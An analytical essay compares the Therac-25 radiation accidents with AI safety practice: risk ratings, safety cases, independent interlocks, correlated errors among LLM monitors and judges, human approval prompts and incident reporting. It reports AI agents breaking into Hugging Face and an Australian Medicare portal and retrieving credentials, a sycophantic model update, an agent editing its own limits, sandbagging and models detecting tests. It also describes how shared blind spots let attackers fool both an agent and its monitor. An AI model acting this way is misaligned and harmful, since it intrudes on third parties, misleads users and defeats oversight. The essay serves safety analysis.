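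OpenAI's safeguards also failed in July 2026, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running a model in a closed-off computing environment. Both examples come from one company, but the National Academies write that machine learning researchers in general seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, and that developers have already put some systems into public use without ensuring that they are safe. People who work on safety-critical systems are more sceptical of machine learning, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of it.

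#### Ratings of what a model can do

Developers also publish risk ratings, which might look like a modern version of AECL's probabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

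These ratings describe what a model could do, without estimating how often it will do it. They are therefore closer to Leveson's advice to design for the worst case than to AECL's fault tree. They can also lead a company to be more careful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After that finding and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour and its own safeguards.

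The weaker part of the framework is the judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because it rests largely on tests, which can miss problems. A capability rating can also be too low if a model deliberately underperforms, which OpenAI lists as a subject for research.

#### Arguments that somebody can attack

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI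 calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

AECL also had an argument of this kind, a structured fault tree with a report that stated its assumptions, including the fatal one. But the sentence the Yakima physicist quoted contained only the result. A safety case would not have helped much if AECL had written it for itself and nobody had challenged it.

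OpenAI's proposal does provide for challenges to the safety case. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second employee would look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument. If somebody found a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI would pause all affected runs.

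The rule about new problems addresses AECL's mistake most directly. The Hamilton overdose should have made AECL doubt its entire 1983 analysis, but the company repaired one suspected part and announced that the risk had fallen further. OpenAI has a similar rule for alerts from its monitoring systems. According to Help Net Security, when an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At Yakima, AECL and the hospital instead assumed that the machine was safe until somebody could show otherwise.

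Under the proposal, the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes would all work for OpenAI, which wants the training run to succeed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The guidelines also ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Good test results would be less reassuring if it did. By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards. Outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge their arguments.

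A company might also know that its safeguards are inadequate and carry on because its rivals do. That would be a different failing from AECL's, and better risk estimates would not fix it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause in training as a reason for common standards. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. It suggests basing common thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to measure, but developers would still have to find out how closely it is related to the difficulty of monitoring a model.

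## What would an independent safeguard be for a learned system?

An independent safeguard still works when the system it is meant to back up has failed. The Therac-25 had very few, while its predecessor, the Therac-20, had several and ran some of the same software. Comparing the two machines is therefore about as close to a controlled experiment as accident history usually gets.

### One bug in two machines

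AECL and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older CGR accelerator. The computer only made the accelerator more convenient to use, and the machine could work without it. The two companies kept the accelerator's original protections, including mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and, according to Leveson and Turner, decided not to duplicate all the old protections.

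The programmers of the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 both started from the software of an earlier model, the Therac-6. AECL also copied some Therac-20 routines into the Therac-25 for electron treatments. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the copying, which came to light after a physicist found one of the Therac-25's deadly bugs in a Therac-20.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had a Therac-20 used for teaching that blew fuses when new students operated it. After the second Tyler accident, he tried to reproduce the fault on the Therac-20 and failed. He took two months to connect the blown fuses with the accident. Through experiments, he noticed that certain sequences of corrections were associated with blown fuses, and he worked out that the Tyler bug was responsible. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept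 the beam from turning on, so the bug put no patient in danger.

This is an imperfect experiment because the machines differed in power and accelerator design, and because Borger's discovery concerns only the Tyler bug, not whatever caused the other overdoses. It is still better evidence than a comparison of accident rates, because the bug occurred repeatedly on the Therac-20 and the circuits kept the beam off.

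The fuses also hid the bug. Staff could replace a blown fuse and carry on, so software that had never hurt anybody looked safe to reuse. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume software is safe in a new machine because people have used it heavily in an old one. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a filter that blocks a model's dangerous requests a few times a week. If nobody counts what the filter blocks, the model will seem well behaved, and somebody may decide the filter is a waste of money.

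### The sensor that AECL did not fit

After the Hamilton overdose in July 1985, the Ontario Cancer Foundation hired an independent consultant. He reported in September that the Therac-25 needed something other than the computer to verify the turntable's position, and suggested a potentiometer, a component whose electrical resistance changes as a shaft turns. In November, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for such an independent interlock. The Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, mentioning four turntable incidents there, but AECL did not install one.

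AECL's redesign of the turntable's three switches protected patients if one broke, but the same program still read all three. At Yakima in January 1987, the program skipped its position check just as the operator gave a command, so the condition of the switches made no difference, and the beam came on with the turntable in the field-light position. A separate sensor that could hold the beam off by itself would very probably have prevented that overdose.

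It might not have prevented the two accidents at Tyler. The turntable had moved to the electron position, as the corrected prescription required, while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Each setting was safe for its own type of treatment, but the combination was deadly. To catch it, an interlock would have had to compare the turntable's position with the beam's strength, or react to the radiation itself.

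In February 1987 AECL finally announced a potentiometer and a hardware interlock for the turntable, along with a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Some clinics had already added their own safeguards. Vancouver had installed an interlock to check the current from the electron gun, which AECL called redundant. The other users sensibly disagreed, since a backup is there for when the main protection fails.

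After the Tyler accidents, AECL first had clinics remove the cap of the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with electrical tape. This blocked the only route to an overdose that anybody understood at the time. Nine months later, the second Yakima patient received an overdose by a different route. An interlock blocks the hazard itself, so its designer does not need to know every route that leads to it. An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that his centre could not possibly find all the ways the Therac-25's software might fail. Nobody can list all the ways a large neural network might fail either, so this argument for interlocks is at least as strong for learned systems.

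Interlocks can also be wrong. In AECL's description of the new turntable circuit, the FDA found "high" signals where there should have been "low" ones, and vice versa. But the circuit was simple enough that a reviewer could find the error by reading the description.

### What an interlock needs

A good interlock on a radiotherapy machine checks a simple, measurable condition, such as the angle of a turntable. Its hardware keeps working when the computer goes wrong. It also has a safe state, with the beam off, because a patient who misses a treatment can usually return the next day.

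AI systems vary a lot in whether anyone can state a simple condition for a safeguard to check. Suppose a company has an agent pay its invoices. An ordinary program can refuse any payment above $1,000 and any payment to an account that is not on an approved list. Because the program only compares numbers, it works the same way whether the agent misread the invoice, fell for a fraud or failed in a way nobody has thought of. But its protection is narrow. It would allow payment of a fraudulent $900 invoice from an approved supplier, and perhaps ten of them.

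A chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking a medicine is much harder to guard, because no instrument can detect bad advice. A list of forbidden words would block good answers and miss bad ones, so a person or another model has to read and judge the answer. This is part of what Dobbe meant in warning that engineers cannot easily specify what a flexible AI system must never do.

Separation is easier to achieve if the developer plans for it. Suppose the payment limit is in a settings file that the agent has permission to edit. The agent may change the limit while trying to finish its task, because agents sometimes act outside the limits their developers intended. The developer can instead run the check on another machine, under an account the agent cannot use, and give only that machine the bank password. Separate hardware is not strictly necessary, since Leveson and Turner note that engineers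 can also build protection against software errors into software. In either case, the fault that produces a dangerous request must not be able to disable the check that would refuse it.

The safe state depends on the task. An agent that has only drafted an email can stop without harm, but one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the old copy until somebody has checked the new one. A fast-moving car has no similarly simple fix, because stopping suddenly on a busy road can cause a crash.

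### The brakes on Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy by deactivating Volvo's braking and collision warning without fully replacing them.

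Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as the car approached at 45 mph. It tracked her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system kept changing its classification, and each time it treated her as a new object and lost its record of where she had been going. About a second before the impact, it determined that it could not avoid her. "Action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, then held back the brakes. The design left emergency braking to the person in the driver's seat, but the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the system had no way to alert that person.

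A rough calculation gives an idea of what a working backup could have done. A car that brakes hard on a dry road slows by about 7 metres per second every second. From 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, it stops in

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in about one and a half seconds, so a device that started to brake two seconds before the impact could have prevented the collision. Hard braking with only one second left would have reduced the speed at impact from the actual 39 mph to about 25. These figures don't include the short delay before brakes take hold, and they don't show how soon Volvo's system would have reacted to a woman with a bicycle in the dark.

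Like AECL, Uber started from a design with working protections and left some out in favour of its own software. But Uber had more of an excuse. It told investigators that it had disabled the emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic driving, and IEEE Spectrum adds that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. A false alarm on the Therac-20 only blew a fuse, while a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause a collision behind it. It is also much harder to detect an imminent collision than to measure the angle of a turntable.

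These reasons justified adapting the backup, but not driving on public roads without an adequate replacement. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking and collision warning available while its own system was driving, so the two could evidently work together. The NTSB judged that this change reduced the risk of testing.

### When the safeguard is another model

When nobody can state a simple condition, developers often use a second model to check the first. For instance, the second model may flag dangerous actions in an agent's plan or grade a chatbot's answers. The risk is a common-cause failure, in which both models fail together because they share a weakness.

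The Therac-25's dose display failed in this way at Tyler. It worked well enough during ordinary treatments, when nobody needed it as a safeguard, but the beam that burned the patients also overwhelmed the ion chambers that supplied its reading.

How much a shared weakness matters is easy to underestimate. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action one time in 10,000. If the misses are correlated, the chance that both fail is

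p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the chance that either monitor misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.01 and a fairly modest ρ of 0.2, the result is about 0.0021, or one action in 480. The second monitor still helps, but the pair fails about 21 times as often as independent monitors would.

#### Twenty-seven programmers

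Software engineers had a similar hope long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer compares the results or takes a vote. The idea comes from hardware, where engineers fit spare copies of a part in case one breaks. N-version programming works well if programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program from the same specification without communicating. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, and that most of these joint failures came from a few categories of fault. *A Systematic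 Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) explains that the programmers tended to interpret ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way and to choose similar designs. Keeping them from communicating could not prevent this, because they worked from the same specification and had similar educations.

A later partial replication by Hatton also found that the versions did not fail independently, but Hatton argued that several versions can still be more reliable than one. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust the multiplied probabilities, but not to give up on using several versions.

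#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models may well have more in common than 27 programming students, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. If a question has four options and both models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they will agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture.

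This suggests buying the checker from a different company. But the correlation was also higher among more accurate models, which makes it harder to find a checker that is accurate and also makes different errors. One possible explanation is that some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models tend to give the same ones. Even if so, a second model that gives the same wrong answer offers no protection against it.

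Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on how much a panel of such judges is worth. Among ten language models that judged answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives nearly the same result:

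n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, about 4.8 here, so a developer who kept adding judges with the same average correlation would never get the equivalent of five independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two systems, one came out significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when run at high effort. The study included only two decision models, so it is weak evidence about the whole class. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades, in which case part of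 the overlap is agreement on doubtful cases.

All these measurements come from models that answered questions or graded work. The errors of models that watch for dangerous actions could be more or less correlated, and attackers could cause more shared errors by searching for wording that fools both the agent and its monitor. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A developer could test monitors the same way, by planting known dangerous actions and counting how many every monitor misses. A small set would expose a large overlap. But to support a claim that two monitors jointly miss fewer than one dangerous action in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 planted actions with no joint miss, by the same arithmetic that applies to a clean safety record.

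An ordinary program that enforces a payment limit is worse at interpreting text than any language model, but persuasive text has no effect on it. It therefore makes sense to enforce an agent's measurable limits in ordinary code and use a second model only for what the code cannot check.

### The operator as a safeguard

Developers of agents also use people as safeguards, by requiring someone to approve an action the agent proposes before the surrounding program carries it out. The closest equivalent on the Therac-25 was the "P" key, which let an operator resume treatment after a pause.

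*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, contains testimony from an operator involved in one of the overdoses. She had become insensitive to malfunctions because the machine stopped so often and most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. At Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after each of five attempts. The operator pressed "P" to continue after each of the first four, but after the fifth that no longer worked. A technician then found nothing wrong with the machine, which was also fairly common.

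An earlier change had weakened another check on the operator's work. Originally the operator set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them at the terminal, and the computer compared the two. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL changed the software before the first machine went into a hospital. Pressing the return key now copied the value from the treatment room, which meant the computer compared each copied value with itself.

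In November 1985 Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL to make the machine end the treatment after any dose-rate malfunction, instead of pausing it, so that the operator would have to reset the machine. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" to continue, from five to three. After the Tyler accidents it still proposed to keep the pause for some faults in dose rate and beam alignment. The FDA objected and AECL yielded in December 1986, but the machine at Yakima did not yet have the changes when an operator pressed "P" there the following month.

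#### Dickerson's case against human approval

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, used this history in Military Times in March 2026 to criticize the phrase "human in the loop". He started from a series of outages at Amazon, apparently caused by AI coding tools, but was especially worried about military uses of AI. He argued that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure, not a safeguard. Nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, he said, and the person's skills fade until they can no longer judge what the machine is doing. He thinks the appearance of oversight is worse than none, because it makes everybody confident.

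The article is an opinion piece and offers examples, not measurements. Its account of the "P" key broadly matches the record, but Dickerson also writes that the operator's confirmation was supposed to guarantee the Therac-25's safety. The operator's testimony suggests otherwise. She had understood from her training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She was relying on the machine to protect the patient, and nobody seems to have told her that her confirmation was meant to do that.

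The "P" key was also only partly to blame for the overdoses, because it mattered only after the beam had fired once. At Yakima in 1987, AECL's measurements put each burst at 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so a full stop after the first would have roughly halved the dose but still left an enormous overdose. At Tyler in April 1986, the operator did not press "P". She heard a loud noise and ran into the room, and the patient died from that single burst. This supports Leveson and Turner's view that the user interface was "a side issue". Better messages and a stricter reset would have helped some patients, but the Therac-20's circuits would have protected patients from the Tyler bug whatever the operator did.

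Uber's crash is better evidence of the false confidence that Dickerson describes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. A related problem is automation bias, in which a person looks at a machine's answer but accepts it too readily. The NTSB faulted Uber for not recognising the risk of complacency or taking effective measures against it. Uber had also left emergency braking to the operator, relying on her in place of a protection that could have worked without her.

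But the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She could have seen Herzberg by looking up. The operator at Tyler in March 1986 could not have protected her patient by concentrating harder, because the dose display was wrong and she could neither see nor hear him. Leveson similarly writes that relying on operators to catch errors is unrealistic, particularly if they have no means to do it.

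#### What an approval prompt would have to offer

A person who approves an agent's actions can run into both problems. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The person will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, after about 2,000 harmless ones, and by then may be approving out of habit. Fewer requests would help. An ordinary program can reduce them by allowing harmless actions (such as reading a public web page), refusing forbidden ones, and passing on only the cases that need judgement.

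The person also needs information that does not come from the agent. If an agent asks to "remove temporary files" but has misidentified which files are temporary, its description will contain the same mistake as its plan. A list of the files, produced by the program that would delete them, lets the person check the description. At Tyler, an ion chamber that could measure the full beam would have provided the same kind of check.

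Leveson proposes that interfaces should make it easy to reach or stay in a safe state and hard to leave one. The Therac-25 did the opposite, since an operator could continue after a fault by pressing one key but needed a full reset once the machine had stopped properly. An approval prompt that treats the Enter key as "yes" has the same defect. A developer could instead require the person to type a folder's name before the agent's program will delete it. This is slower, and people will tolerate it only if it happens rarely, so it suits actions that nobody can undo.

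## Are reports of harm from AI dismissed as the Therac-25 reports were?

AECL had heard in some form about all four earlier injuries by 11 April 1986, when the Therac-25 gave its fifth massive overdose. After one of them, it redesigned the turntable's switches. After the other three, its staff told each clinic that the machine could not have done what people there suspected. OpenAI's handling of two recent problems resembles AECL's in some ways, but OpenAI did not deny either one.

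### What AECL heard and what it replied

On 3 June 1985, a patient at the Kennestone clinic felt a "tremendous force of heat" when the beam came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The patient's skin was warm but unmarked. When it reddened and swelled, her doctor at first put this down to her cancer or a normal reaction to treatment, and her doctors kept sending her back to the same machine. About two weeks after the overdose, the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, noticed matching redness on her back, as though a burn had gone through her body.

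Tim Still, a hospital physicist, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam. A concentrated beam would explain the patient's burn. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said this could not happen.

AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the incident to it before the patient's lawsuit arrived in March 1986, "although some rather odd questions had been posed by Tim Still". According to the physicist at Tyler, Still said AECL was officially notified of the suit in November 1985, and an FDA memo also gives November. If Still never mentioned an injury, the engineers may have thought they were answering a technical query. But hospital physicists rarely ask such questions out of curiosity, and FDA investigators noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents.

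AECL took the next report more seriously. Within days of the Hamilton overdose on 26 July 1985, the clinic suspected the machine and took it out of service, and AECL sent an engineer. On 1 August, AECL wrote to four American clinics, asking them to check the turntable's position by eye and to stop treatment if a certain error message appeared with an incorrect dose. It did not tell them that a patient had been injured.

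On 31 January 1986, the hospital at Yakima wrote to AECL about a patient's striped burn. AECL's technical support supervisor replied on 24 February that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error. He added that there had apparently been no similar damage to other patients. He may have thought a burn without stripes was not similar, or he may not have known about the accident at Hamilton. The hospital believed its case was the only one and saw no reason to investigate further.

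A month later, after the first Tyler overdose, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, says he asked whether AECL knew of any other overexposures, and that its staff, including the quality assurance manager, said they knew of none. This is only Hager's account, but if it is accurate, their answer was false, because AECL itself had investigated the Hamilton injury. AECL's engineers suggested that an electrical fault was to blame instead. An independent firm ruled that out, and the clinic went back to treating patients. The fault that had caused the first overdose then killed another man.

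### Why nobody put the cases together

A single unexplained burn is weak evidence against a machine. Suppose, for illustration, that each clinic sees one every ten years for reasons unrelated to its accelerator. A given clinic then has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing at least one in any ten months, which is unlucky but not suspicious. Across eleven clinics, the expected number is

11 × (10/12) × (1/10) ≈ 0.9

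and the chance of four or more is only about 1.4 per cent. Anyone who knew about all four injuries between June 1985 and March 1986 would have had much better reason to suspect the Therac-25 than any one hospital had.

Only AECL was in a position to know about all four. American rules required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals did not have to report anything to the manufacturer or the FDA. The system therefore relied on a company to recognise its own product's failures, and AECL was convinced that an overdose was impossible. The FDA apparently did not learn of the Kennestone case until after the Tyler accidents, which it first heard about from the Texas health department.

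Regulators could also misjudge a case they knew about. The FDA classified the recall after the Hamilton accident as Class II, which is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm.

In 1989 the head of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told lawmakers that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The figure combines deaths with malfunctions that may have hurt nobody, so the FDA may have missed a smaller share of the deaths. Still, a regulator that learns of so few problems will probably miss a pattern spread over a few clinics.

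The clinics learned about each other's accidents mostly through personal contacts until 1986, when they formed a user group to share the information that the reporting system had not passed on. The group first met at a conference of medical physicists, where all the users present complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not wish to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". In the group's newsletter, Still listed eight problems with the machine and asked whether its safety relied too much on software.

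In March 1987 the users met again, this time with AECL and both countries' regulators. They agreed on a list of changes in one day, and AECL put three of the hardware changes users wanted into its final repair plan. AECL still refused to show users the code. Its representative said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them.

The Therac-25's users succeeded partly because they were experts. A hospital physicist can measure a beam and knows the physicists at other hospitals. There were also only eleven machines to keep track of. Someone who gets harmful advice from a chatbot usually has no instruments or professional association and doesn't know who else got the same advice.

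### The sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's checks did not stop it.

When OpenAI trained this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, so the new score probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

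OpenAI's experts talk to a model before its release to see how it behaves, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and had not been asked to look specifically for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The experts' impressions were the only reason to hold back the update, and OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

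Willison (2025) wrote on a software blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule its human testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. Both criticisms were made in hindsight. If testers find something slightly off in most updates, including harmless ones, their doubts are weak evidence that a particular release is harmful. OpenAI has not published how often testers raise such doubts.

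The OpenAI case resembles the one at Yakima, where staff discounted a visible injury partly because AECL had claimed a huge improvement in safety. In both cases people trusted a reassuring number over evidence that was harder to quantify. But OpenAI's testers reported only a vague unease, which was much easier to dismiss in good faith than a burn.

OpenAI also reacted much faster than AECL once the problem was public. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. AECL first advised clinics to stop routine treatment in February 1987, at the regulators' request and 20 months after the first overdose. OpenAI had the advantages of running every copy of the model itself and having an older version ready, and it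 was willing to use them. It also promised to block future releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good.

#### Harm that people do not notice

A burned patient has reason to complain, but a user who enjoys flattery may give a thumbs-up to an answer that harms him. A company that relies on ratings could therefore see approval rise as a model gets worse. Some users evidently did object to this update, since OpenAI counted user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend, but the people most at risk may have been the least likely to object.

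Even a well-meaning investigator would struggle to count the victims. Suppose that ten million people used the updated model for four days, and that 1,000 of them would have made a ruinous decision in that time anyway. Chance could move that number up or down by about 60. If the model caused another 50 ruinous decisions, the total of 1,050 would look normal, and nobody could tell which 50 people would have decided differently without it. OpenAI can compare users who received an update with users who did not, which AECL could hardly have done, but it would have to find out what those people did after they closed the chat.

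The doctors at Kennestone had an easier problem. Few things besides a beam of radiation could have burned a woman on both sides of her body, and once they accepted that radiation had caused the burn, they had one obvious machine to examine.

### The Medicare portal

A break-in by an AI agent is easier to trace than a bad conversation, because the agent's developer usually keeps a record of its actions. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products.

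OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way into the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patients' records.

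Nobody in Australia noticed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

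OpenAI also missed the breach at first. It found it only after the Hugging Face attack in July, when it searched the records of billions of earlier runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an Australian government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability four days after that. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so the government caused some of the delay.

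Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI wanted to know more before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his other explanation, that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

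After a month of investigation, OpenAI's email was still inaccurate. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later said that the model had retrieved some. Waiting for the facts is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes people's time and a wrong explanation can mislead them. But OpenAI could have sent an equally imperfect warning in August and corrected it later, which would have given the agency a chance to fix the flaw before anybody else found it.

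AECL warned its American customers within a week of the Hamilton overdose, much faster than OpenAI warned Australia. But unlike OpenAI's warning, which described the break-in, AECL's left out the injury, so a clinic that knew only about a possible switch problem could not connect it with a patient's burn. AECL also told at least two hospitals that it knew of no similar cases, and there is no sign that OpenAI made a comparable denial to Australia. OpenAI did not dismiss its discovery, since it accepted that its model was responsible, but it kept the news to itself for too long.

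OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is encouraging but early evidence of change, since it happened the week before the hearing, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny.

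### Records that nobody reads

Kennestone had no printed record of its overdose. When users later asked AECL for a permanent log to help diagnose faults, AECL replied that the computer had too little memory. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in from the day it happened, but took almost two months to find it.

Leveson described this problem in 2017, writing that audit trails had become common but that organisations collected so much data that they struggled to spot a rising risk until after a serious accident. The week before the Australian hearing, according to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day on AI models to help review around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. Those models may share some blind spots with the agents they check. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents.

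Anthropic, a rival developer, told the hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. But a company that searches its own records decides what counts as an incident, much as AECL did, and outsiders have little ability to check its findings.

Researchers have tried to build a shared record of AI failures outside the companies. By 2023 the public AI Incident Database, inspired by a database of aviation accidents, held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* argues that AI failures recur largely because developers do not know about earlier ones. It cites a Google system that labelled black people as gorillas in 2015 and a Meta system that labelled black men as primates in 2021.

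Ignorance explains much of what happened at Yakima, where AECL had told the staff that there were no other cases. It explains less about Meta, because the Google case was notorious. Meta's engineers may well have known about it but lacked a good test or enough time to use one. A public database also records only harm that somebody has noticed and attributed to AI, which would exclude most of the damage from a flattering chatbot.

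### What developers have to report now

Some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest.

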